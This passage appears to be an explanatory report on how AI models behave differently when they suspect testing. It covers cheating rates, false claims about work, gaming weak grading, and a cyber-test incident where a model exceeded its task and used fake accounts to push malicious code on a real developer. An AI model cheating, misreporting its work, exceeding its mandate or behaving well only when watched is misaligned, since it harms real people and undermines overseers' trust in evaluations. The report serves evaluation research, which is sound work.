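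peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried a simple experiment on Claude Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. The task offered a tempting way to cheat. In some runs, peralice added a line at the start of the prompt to say that the environment was part of a benchmark that "measures agent behaviour".

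| Model | Cheated, original prompt | Cheated, told about the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

peralice calls these results tentative, since they come from one task and a couple of days' work. The added line might also have worked as a hint that shortcuts would count against the model, in which case Fable 5.2 was just better at taking the hint. Still, on peralice's wider set of tests for cheating, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Claude Opus 5.5, but it seemed to make false claims about its work and exploit weak grading about as often. In one case it misreported the numbers in its own code. The improvement may be largest where the trap is easiest to recognise.

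A test could greatly understate how often a model misbehaves in ordinary work. Suppose, for example, that a model misbehaves in 1% of cases when it suspects a test and in 20% when it doesn't. If it is suspicious in 95% of test runs, testers will see misbehavior in about 2% of them. If it is suspicious in only 10% of its ordinary work, it will misbehave there about 18% of the time. Running more tests of the same kind wouldn't correct the error, and would make the testers more confident in the 2% figure.

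Suspicion can also accompany worse behaviour. In July 2026, AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. AISI had left internet access on, and the model's usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one run, it used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code.

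*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the incident in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

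Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to take misconduct seriously even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good conduct is harder to interpret, because a model that suspects it is being tested may be behaving well only for the test. In its assessment of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as low, up from very low previously. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

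Newer models did better than Mythos 5 in the investigators' tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains the improvement.
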